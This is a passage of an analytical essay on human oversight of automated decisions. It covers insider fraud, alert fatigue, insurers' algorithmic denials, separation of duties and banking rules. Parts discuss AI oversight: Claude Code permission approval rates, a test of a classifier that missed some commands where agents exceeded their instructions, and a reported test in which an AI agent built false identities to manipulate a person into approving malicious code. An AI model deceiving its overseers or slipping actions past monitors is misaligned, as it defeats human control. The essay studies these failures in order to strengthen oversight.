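Managers also put too much faith in a single safeguard. Bunn and Sagan report a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal without being detected under the inspection procedures in use. Similarly, a lender might rely entirely on a supervisor's signature to control overrides, but a supervisor in a hurry may approve requests without checking them.

A second safeguard adds little if staff know when it is off. At a Russian nuclear institute, people leaving the vault area had to pass two radiation monitors, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the American monitor, so staff switched it off, and every insider knew this. Operators likewise learn which decisions get a second review. Cummings and colleagues recommend that financial firms examine activity that falls below the threshold for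 a manager's approval.

Insiders may be able to watch an investigation into themselves. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him. An operator who can read the reports that auditors use would have a similar advantage.

Warning signs don't help if managers find it easier to ignore them. Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, openly defended suicide bombing for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, yet his formal evaluations remained positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the army was short of officers with his training, and his superiors at one base knew he would soon move to another. A bank manager who suspects an operator may also prefer to transfer him with a good reference to another office, where he will handle new applicants.

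In the CERT sabotage study, 97% of the insiders had worried colleagues or supervisors before they acted. Bunn and Sagan use this figure to show that organisations overlook obvious signs. It is weaker evidence that the signs can identify offenders, because the researchers already knew who the saboteurs were when they looked for earlier trouble. Many people who never harm their employer also worry their colleagues at some point.

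### Applying the research to overrides

Malicious insiders are rare, so most people who show even good warning signs will be honest. Mika Aalto of the security company Hoxhunt, quoted by SecureWorld, describes insider threats as "needles in boxes of needles". Suppose that 5 of 1,000 operators take bribes, and that warning signs appear in 97% of the corrupt operators, as they did in the saboteurs, and in 10% of the honest ones. Managers would suspect about 5 corrupt operators and 100 honest ones, so fewer than one suspicion in twenty would be correct. If only 2% of honest operators showed the signs, about one suspicion in five would be correct.

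If many suspicions turn out to be false, investigators may stop taking them seriously, as guards did with alarms at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system there produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. When three protesters broke in one night in 2012, they set off several detectors and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium before anyone responded. False suspicions may also change how honest operators behave. If an unusual approval brings an investigation, it is safer for them to accept the AI's recommendation, even when it is wrong.

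Better evidence would come from comparing dishonest employees with honest ones in the same job. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Deanna Caputo and others at the research organisation MITRE, in which volunteers sought similar information while playing either malicious or harmless insiders. The two groups behaved somewhat differently. But a search for secret files involves many actions that can be compared, whereas an operator can make a corrupt override by opening a file he is supposed to open and choosing one of two answers.

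Research on prosecuted crimes may also miss the frauds that matter most here. Victims often avoid prosecution because it is expensive, hard to win or embarrassing. Nobody can prosecute a fraud that remains hidden, and the average of 32 months to detection leaves such frauds out. Biased operators are also largely absent from this research, because they take no money and may cause their employer no obvious loss.

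The main methods that exposed frauds in the 2012 study could miss a corrupt override. Where the method of detection was known, audits had caught 41% of the frauds, and non-technical means such as customers' complaints and colleagues' suspicions had caught another 39%. Software had caught only 6%. In one case, a bank investigated after twelve customers complained about missing deposits, but a borrower who has paid for an approval will not complain. An auditor may find nothing wrong either. One loan processor in the study was caught because she had removed documents from her own loan file, whereas the file behind a corrupt override can be complete.

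Much of the evidence in the Michigan and Amazon cases was in cash, phone calls, text messages and online payments rather than in the record of decisions. Cummings and colleagues recommend that employers check for unexplained wealth when they periodically reinvestigate staff, but few employers can see an employee's private messages or bank account.

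## How honest operators are deceived, pressured or worn down

An honest operator can make the same decision as a bribed one because she is too tired to read the file, afraid of missing a target, or wrong about the facts. Often the harm comes from her failure to override the system. If the system wrongly recommends refusing a loan and she accepts the recommendation, the applicant is refused just as he would have been by a prejudiced operator, and the override log has no entry for the case.

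### Too many requests to read

Suppose a fraud detector flags 400 loan applications a day, of which only four are fraudulent, and the team has time to read 100. After a few weeks the operators expect each file to be harmless and clear it at a glance. Security staff call this alert fatigue. The queue keeps growing, so managers raise the detector's threshold until it flags only 100 applications a day. The threshold is now set by the size of the team, and nobody looks at the other 300 applications.

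Fatigue can raise or lower the override rate, because tired operators tend to choose the easiest response. In fraud review, the easiest response is to clear the flag, which counts as an override, so the rate rises. When an AI agent asks permission to act, the easiest response is to approve, which is not an override, so the rate falls.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command, and a user who refuses is overriding it. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Users can also decide which commands need permission, and many have used this power to reduce the number of requests they receive. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting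 some shell commands run without permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

The 97% figure does not by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. If a share p of requests is dangerous, and a user rejects a share c of the dangerous requests and a share f of the harmless ones, then

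approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f

If one request in 200 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request and turns down 2.5% of the harmless ones approves 97% of all requests. A user who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous requests and turns down 2.9% of the harmless ones also approves 97%. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan just because they want something different.

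Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic knew which request should be refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline fits alert fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product.

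The change made "auto mode" the default for many users, so that an automated classifier reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, and missed six that a tester had caught. In the earlier post, it did somewhat worse, letting through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands.

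An organisation could use such a filter to choose what its operators review. At those rates, a filter that screened 10,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous, would block about 40 harmless commands and 41 dangerous ones. An operator reviewing those 81 would have good reason to read each one, since about half should be refused. But eight or nine dangerous commands would go ahead without anyone seeing them. Whoever configures the filter also decides what the operators oversee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every command carefully.

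Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than manipulative AI agents. This is one practitioner's judgement, but his own team has to approve dozens of AI-written code changes on some days. He suggests keeping human review for irreversible actions.

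### The predicted length of stay at naviHealth

Managers can also penalise operators for disagreeing with a system. The best-known allegations concern naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for private Medicare plans and has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth Group since 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care.

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to these estimates. According to *Denied by AI*, the series' Online Journalism Awards entry, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees who did not comply faced dismissal. An Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database put the 2022 target at 3%. One case manager told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind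 on paperwork.

For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target may have applied to totals instead of individual patients, but it would still have been tight. A case manager with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, would have had 3.4 days to spare across all of them. If one patient needed an extra week, others would have had to leave earlier than predicted.

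UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides coverage. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the algorithm as a support tool that helps staff and patients plan care. The memorandum says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and that a coordinator who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually.

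Both accounts could be partly true. Physicians may make every denial, while a target for coordinators affects which cases the coordinators approve themselves and which they refer. If so, the important question is how independently physicians judge those referrals. STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a case in which a naviHealth physician cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before her insurer denied payment. The physician also asserted that she had sufficiently recovered, so the estimate was part of the argument but may not have decided the outcome.

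Patients' families sued in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The 90% covers only appealed denials, so some people are wrong to call it the error rate. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases, or may have been too ill or discouraged to appeal.

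Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit in February 2025, ruling that federal law pre-empted those claims. Two contract claims survived, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported. They concern whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, including information about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. UnitedHealth had argued that staff pay and disciplinary records were irrelevant, although such records could help show whether employees were penalised for departing from the tool's estimates. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all of the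 allegations. In late October the court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of a wider class of patients.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Another insurer, Cigna, used a system called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions that justified a given test or procedure. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that when the diagnosis wasn't on the list, Cigna doctors rejected the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

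These speeds are stronger evidence of inadequate review than a high approval rate. A careful reviewer might agree with a system 97% of the time, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The speeds do not prove that the doctors were lazy, because former employees said the process did not show doctors the patient records. The doctors could nominally override the system, but the people who controlled the list had far more influence. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after its officials estimated that doing so would lead to over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

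Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the list, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company was entitled to refuse. But he also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, which is hard to reconcile with Cigna's denial.

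Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case. The judge found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they and Cigna proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request for class certification and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. There is a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

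### What happens when the override rate becomes a target

Managers might reward staff for keeping the number of overrides low, thinking that a well-designed system should need few. The override rate then measures how well staff have met the target rather than how often they disagree with the system.

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. With no limit on overrides, she corrects 80 of the errors, misses 20, and mistakenly changes 20 sound recommendations. Her override rate is 10%, and 40 of her final decisions are wrong. If her manager then sets a ceiling of 2%, she can make only 20 overrides. Even if all 20 are correct, 80 wrong recommendations stand.

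| Rule | Overrides | Agreement with the system | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 100 | 90% | 40 |
| At most 2% | 20 | 98% | 80 |
| At least 15% | 150 | 85% | 88 |

The ceiling doubles the number of wrong decisions while making the system look more accurate. If analysts later retrain the system on the final decisions, they will also teach it that those 80 errors were correct.

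A minimum override rate, which an organisation might impose to prove that its operators aren't rubber-stamping, can do as much harm. The operator in the example would have to make 50 more overrides, and if she chose them at random from the recommendations she had accepted, about 49 would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The reported naviHealth target limited how far stays could depart from the prediction, so it would have worked like a maximum override rate even though it did not count overrides.

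Organisations can still record the override rate and investigate when it changes. The trouble starts when somebody's pay or job depends on it.

### Time standards and protected dissent

A time standard limits how many cases a manager can give one operator. At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of roughly 31 doctors full-time for two months. Muney objected that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, handled by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such claims. A time standard might therefore have led Cigna to deny fewer claims rather than review them more carefully. That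 would have suited patients but raised the cost of insurance.

Limiting the daily caseload works better than setting a minimum number of minutes per file, because an operator can leave a file open while doing something else. Even a small caseload doesn't ensure that operators use the extra time to read.

Operators also need protection when they disagree with the system. An employer can rule that nobody may lose pay or a job for their override rate alone, and give staff a way to report pressure to someone outside their chain of command. The rule should protect the act of disagreeing, but managers must still be able to act if an independent reviewer finds that an operator's overrides are repeatedly wrong. Dishonest operators would get the same protection. A bribed operator could describe his approvals as principled dissent and any questions about them as retaliation, and an investigation that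 respected his rights would take longer. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the alternative is a workforce that agrees with the system out of fear.

### Deception: changing what the operator knows

Even a rested operator with no targets to meet can be deceived, because she can decide only on the information she has. Someone who can't alter the score may be able to alter the evidence she uses to override it. Forged hospital records, for example, can seem to justify an override because the scoring model doesn't consider such records. An outsider may also deceive her about who is requesting an override, for example by posing as a senior colleague.

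AI agents can attempt this too. According to TechTarget, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 on a test in which an agent created false online identities and tried unsuccessfully to manipulate a person into approving malicious code.

The usual remedy is to confirm important facts through a second channel. A bank can contact the hospital using details it found itself, not those on the applicant's letter, and an operator who gets an unusual instruction from a manager can call the manager back on a known number. This takes time and, for medical records, the applicant's consent. It also disadvantages some honest people, such as someone whose clinic has closed or is in a country at war. Overrides exist largely for people with unusual circumstances, who may find it hardest to prove them. A bank could limit the burden by requiring confirmation only when a single document would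 change the outcome.

Garcia suggests proof of physical presence, such as a thumbprint, a camera or a hardware key, when it is unclear whether an approval came from a person. He expects many employees to find this extremely uncomfortable. It also would not show whether the person had been deceived into approving.

Another approach is to limit what the party asking for approval can say to the reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier in auto mode sees a command, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In the company's tests, the classifier was worse at catching unauthorised actions when it could read those explanations and the results of earlier commands. It is unclear whether human reviewers would also do better without this material. A bank that hid every applicant's explanation would lose the information that justifies many corrective overrides. It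 could instead ask the operator to write down a provisional view of the file before reading the explanation, which would take a few extra minutes per case.

### Coercion: using the operator's personal situation

A coerced operator already knows that the decision is wrong, so checking documents won't help. The person coercing her exploits something in her life, such as a debt, a secret, an insecure immigration status or a relative who could be hurt. Requiring a second person's approval makes threatening her less useful, though criminals can coerce both people at once, as they did at the Northern Bank.

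An operator under pressure needs a safe way to refuse. Her employer can give her a confidential contact outside her management, let her hand over a case without explaining why, and offer practical help with debts or personal safety. The employer has to pay for someone to cover her work, and some operators will hand over cases just to avoid difficult ones. The employer will also need to recheck her recent decisions, tactfully enough that reporting a threat doesn't feel like confessing to a crime.

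It is hard to decide how to treat an operator who gave in to a threat once and reports it later. If she expects to lose her job, she has a strong reason to stay silent, and whoever threatened her can now also threaten to expose her. But if the employer forgives anyone who claims to have acted under threat, a bribed operator will make the same claim when he is caught. One compromise is to protect people who come forward before an investigation begins, though this would leave out an operator who was too frightened to speak until someone asked her.

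## Separating the power to override from the power to set thresholds

An employer that can't reliably tell a bribed, threatened or deceived operator from an honest one can still limit the harm any one operator does. The usual method is separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal an abuse. For AI oversight, the most important division is between the power to override the system's decisions and the power to set its thresholds. An operator with both powers can override the system to approve a broker's client who scored 188, then lower the cut-off to 185 so that the broker's next client can pass without appearing in the override log.

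### Two keys and approved procedures

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting stored data. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can defeat the protection. Banks already used the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armies used it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it also applied to computers. The principle guards against an operator who believes a forged hospital record as well as one who takes a bribe.

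Least privilege, another of the principles, means that each person has only the access their job requires. An operator who reviews loan files needs to see the recommendation and record a decision, but she doesn't need to edit the cut-off.

It can be hard to work out who has threshold authority. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a particular user could access a certain file. Checking the user's current permissions isn't enough, because they may be able to change the file's permissions or the list of people who can change them. A bank has to ask the same questions about its cut-off. An operator who can't edit the cut-off still has threshold authority in practice if they can assign themselves a role that allows it.

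The accounting side of the idea comes from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that businesses worry more about improper changes to their records than about secrecy. In their model, staff can change important records only by running procedures that experts have certified to leave the records in a valid state. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which records, and every procedure writes an entry to a log that users can add to but not alter.

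For a lender, "approve an applicant below the cut-off" would be one such procedure and "change the cut-off" another, with a different list of people allowed to run it. Clark and Wilson also barred anyone who certifies a procedure from running it, so whoever approves the scoring rule would not decide applications under it.

Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation fails if staff collude, though they thought it had worked well against fraud in practice. They suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that a dishonest employee can't know in advance whose help he will need.

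### Fixed and case-by-case separation

Fixed separation bars anyone from holding both roles, while case-by-case separation lets one person hold both but not use them on the same matter. For example, a clerk might prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never issue a cheque for a voucher she prepared. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, describe a policy of this kind in commercial use. The access controls in the US government's security criteria could not enforce it alone, because the system has to check who handled the earlier step as well as each person's job.

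Case-by-case separation suits overrides because two operators can check each other's exceptions, so a small office doesn't need a separate team of checkers. The weakness is that the two may agree to sign whatever the other sends.

Fixed separation is the better choice for thresholds, because a threshold change affects every case an operator will decide afterwards. If she approves a lower cut-off, she has in effect approved part of her own future work, and no rule about individual files covers that.

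The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal information systems. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access rights that support the separation. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, though the control's notes recommend that people who administer access should not also administer audit functions. NIST's baselines apply AC-5 only to moderate- and high-impact systems. A different control covers dual authorisation, where two people must approve an action before the system carries it out. A private bank can adopt these controls, though the catalogue does not require it to.

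### Which role needs which power

The following division would keep override authority and threshold authority apart at a medium-sized lender.

| Role | Decide a single case | Request a threshold change | Test the change | Approve the change | Install the change | Read the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Own cases |
| Supervisor | Confirms others' overrides | Yes | No | No | No | Team's cases |
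| Threshold owner | No | No | No | Yes | No | Summaries and test results |
| Independent validator | No | No | Yes | Can block it | No | Data for the test |
| Release engineer | No | No | No | No | Only the approved version | Release history |
| Auditor | No | No | No | No | No | Everything |

Operators can request a threshold change because they are often the first to see that the model is wrong. The threshold owner, who might be a senior credit officer or a committee, can't request changes, so someone else must propose every change. The validator can block a change but can't make one. The auditor has read-only access to everything, so a bribed auditor could hide someone else's abuse but couldn't carry it out.

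The table leaves out the administrator who assigns these roles. That person could defeat the separation by giving one colleague two of them, so assigning roles also needs a second signature.

### Barings: one manager for trading and settlement

The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, is the standard example of what happens when duties are not separated. Nick Leeson ran both the bank's futures trading in Singapore and the back office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid losing trades in an error account numbered 88888. The losses had reached £827 million when the bank failed in February 1995, according to an investigation by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision.

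Barings had been warned about this risk. Its internal auditors visited Singapore in 1994 and reported that Leeson could start a transaction and then have his own staff record it as he wished. They recommended taking away some of his back-office duties, but accepted that he would have to stay closely involved because the back office lacked experienced senior staff. He still controlled both trading and the back office when the bank collapsed.

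Barings also had people outside Singapore who could have stopped him. The London office kept sending money to cover his positions, hundreds of millions of pounds in total, without matching the payments to real client trades. A second person adds very little protection if they supply the money without checking what it is for.

No AI system was involved, but an operator who approves exceptions and also compiles the monthly report on them would have a similar advantage. He could classify his own overrides as something else without needing to falsify a loan file.

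### Moving a cut-off from 200 to 195

Suppose a supervisor notices that operators now approve 30% of the applicants who score in the 190s, up from 15% a year ago. She requests a new cut-off of 190, gives her reasons, and names anyone she knows of who would gain from the change, such as a broker with many clients in that range.

A high override rate is a good reason to open such a request, but it can't show whether the operators or the model are right. ICE changed its detention tool on little more evidence than this. The supervisor also includes loan outcomes in the request. At least two years ago, operators approved 300 applicants with scores in the 190s, and nine of them (3%) have defaulted. The bank earns $500 on a good loan and loses $9,500 on a bad one, so it breaks even at a default rate of 5% and has made money on these overrides.

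The independent validator, who does not report to the supervisor and earns nothing from new lending, finds a flaw in this evidence. Operators chose those 300 people because they had convincing explanations for their low scores. Lowering the cut-off would also admit applicants with poor explanations. Fortunately, the bank had earlier approved 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with scores in the 190s as an experiment.

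| Score | Random approvals | Defaults | Default rate | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 to 194 | 500 | 40 | 8% | $150,000 loss |
| 195 to 199 | 500 | 20 | 4% | $50,000 profit |

The randomly chosen borrowers defaulted twice as often as those the operators had picked (6% against 3%). The operators were good at choosing, which is a reason to let them keep their discretion, not to lend to everyone in the 190s. The table does support a cut-off of 195, but with 500 loans the 4% default rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the true rate could be above 5%. The validator recommends 195 for a limited period.

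The threshold owner reads the request and the validator's report, and approves a threshold of 195 for 30 months, long enough for the first new loans to show results. She also decides in advance what level of missed payments would end the change early, because she would be tempted to explain the figures away if she waited until they arrived.

A release engineer then installs the change. The software accepts only the version that the validator tested, so the engineer can't install 185 by mistake or for a bribe. Afterwards, a colleague compares the live setting with the approved one.

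During the 30 months, the bank tracks missed payments among the newly eligible borrowers. It also marks each approval in the 195 to 199 range as one the old rule would have refused, so that auditors can still find it.

The cut-off returns to 200 after 30 months unless the owner renews the change on new evidence. This prevents a temporary change from becoming permanent because someone forgot about it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a similar default for access to data, in which a system refuses access unless somebody has given permission. The bank can return to 200 sooner if the agreed warning level is reached. One person could safely have the power to do this because the bank has already tested and approved that value.

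The experiment lost the bank $100,000 overall, and a bank that started one only after receiving the request would wait about two years for an answer. For a small adjustment, it might reasonably accept weaker evidence and a shorter trial.

### What a second approver adds

Two-person approval looks very strong if the approvers are independent. If 1% of staff are corrupt, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

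Corrupt colleagues may occur together more often than chance would predict. If p is the share of staff who are corrupt and ρ is the correlation between the two approvers, then

probability that both are corrupt = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, or about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for independent approvers.

| Correlation between approvers | Pairs in which both are corrupt |
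|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the second approver is still worth having, because a single approver would be corrupt 1% of the time and adding the second reduces that risk by a factor of about nine. If the two approvers were independent, the factor would be a hundred. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the risk compared with independent approvers.

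Two approvers who share a manager can fail together, because a manager who wants a broker's loans approved can put pressure on both. The broker can also bribe two people who sit together, and one forged letter can deceive two people who read the same file. Two signatures therefore protect better when they come from different departments than from one team, and better still when the second person confirms the main fact independently.

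Collusion is easier when a corrupt operator can choose who approves his work. In a department of 200 where two people are corrupt, he can send every request to his accomplice. If the system assigns approvers at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested, each request has a 1 in 199 chance of reaching her. Over 100 requests, however, the chance that at least one reaches her is about 40%. Random assignment works because the other requests go to honest colleagues, who may notice something and report it. The system must therefore not let him withdraw a request and resubmit it until he gets the approver he wants.

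These figures also assume that honest approvers catch every corrupt request, but in practice many people sign what a trusted or senior colleague has already signed. If this deference leads honest approvers to let through 20% of corrupt requests, a corrupt operator's request succeeds 20.8% of the time with independent approvers and 28.7% with a correlation of 0.1. If honest approvers missed nothing, the figures would be 1% and 10.9%. In this example, deference raises the success rate more than correlated corruption does.

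An organisation can reduce deference by asking the second approver to record her own view before she sees her colleague's. It also helps if junior staff don't have to confirm their managers' decisions. More reading time would help too, but approvers are likely to have less of it if the organisation doubles the number of signatures without adding staff.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

In 2025 the AI company xAI twice blamed employees for changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that shapes the model's answers to every user. In February users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

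In the more serious case, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

These changes affected system-wide settings rather than individual cases, as if an employee had changed a bank's cut-off overnight without a request or approval. xAI required review, but at least one person could evidently change the live system without it. Under Clark and Wilson's model, the reviewed procedure would have been the only way to alter the prompt.

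xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could see each change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to respond at any hour to harmful answers that its automated systems missed. The checks would restrict threshold authority directly. Publication would help outsiders to find an abuse, but only after it had taken effect, and only if the published prompt matched the one in use.

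In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI said the cause this time was an update to code that fed into the bot. The update was live for 16 hours, and the company did not describe it as unauthorised. Better control over who can change a system doesn't prevent harm from an approved change, so the independent test in the loan example matters as much as the signatures.

### US banking guidance: sound practice without a duty

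American bank regulators describe much of the threshold-change procedure as sound practice but don't require it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, April 2026; the 2011 version was SR 11-7) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by skilled, independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. Under the guidance, internal auditors should judge whether these controls work instead of repeating the validation.

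The guidance does not require a separate validation department. The agencies consider that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on who reports to whom. This gives banks useful flexibility, but outsiders can check a reporting line more easily than they can check rigour. A validator who reports to the head of lending may do excellent work but come under pressure when the head of lending wants a particular result.

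The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that ignoring the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism of a bank. A footnote in the Federal Reserve text explains that regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models may also find it relevant.

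The guidance's definition of a model covers statistical methods but excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Treating a cut-off on its own as such a rule would be a poor reading, because the cut-off determines what the bank does with a statistical score, and the guidance's account of risk includes decisions made from a model's output. However, the guidance contains no instruction to have different people set and override a cut-off.

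The same reform withdrew older advice that was more specific about overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded a bulletin on credit scoring (OCC, 1997) that listed "excessive overrides" among the problems OCC examiners had found. The *Retail Lending* handbook, which has the override-rate formulas, isn't on the list of withdrawn documents, so US examiners still have a way to count overrides. But the joint guidance no longer includes advice on how banks should interpret the count.

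The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. On 4 November, the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure instead of to technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

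Some of the framework's suggestions match steps in the cut-off example. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says a bank may record what a system is allowed to do and reassess its risks, both before deployment and after any material change, and may give someone authority to approve the system at important stages. For riskier uses, examiners may consider whether the people in charge have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable standard, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

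The framework's risk tiers show why it matters whether operators have real authority. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. A bank whose operators accept every recommendation without reading the file might claim the lower tier even though its AI in effect makes the decisions.

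Examiners can also ask about matters that no rule covers. US regulators have been asking banks how they monitor and approve AI agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and whether the bank can audit an agent's decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### EU rules on bank capital

EU law is stricter for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks assign each borrower to a risk grade, and staff can override the model's inputs or result. Under Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must document when staff may do this and who may approve it. It must also record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans perform, both overall and by the person who made the override.

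That last requirement goes well beyond the American guidance. With enough loans, a breakdown by person can reveal an operator whose approved loans keep going bad, which an average across all staff can hide.

The Regulation also comes close to requiring banks to separate the power to override from the power to set thresholds. Article 190 makes a credit risk control unit responsible for designing and overseeing the rating systems, and this unit must be independent of the staff and managers who grant loans. Under Article 143, a bank also needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to a rating system.

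In its 2017 guidelines, the European Banking Authority told banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model and to act when overrides exceed it. This is sensible if banks respond by investigating. If managers instead tell staff to override less, the maximum becomes a target that leaves errors in place.

These duties apply only to banks with permission to use their own models for capital purposes, and they concern the risk grade, not the lending decision itself. Other lenders are not legally bound by them but probably should adopt them as good practice.

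### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many more organisations, because its list of high-risk systems includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

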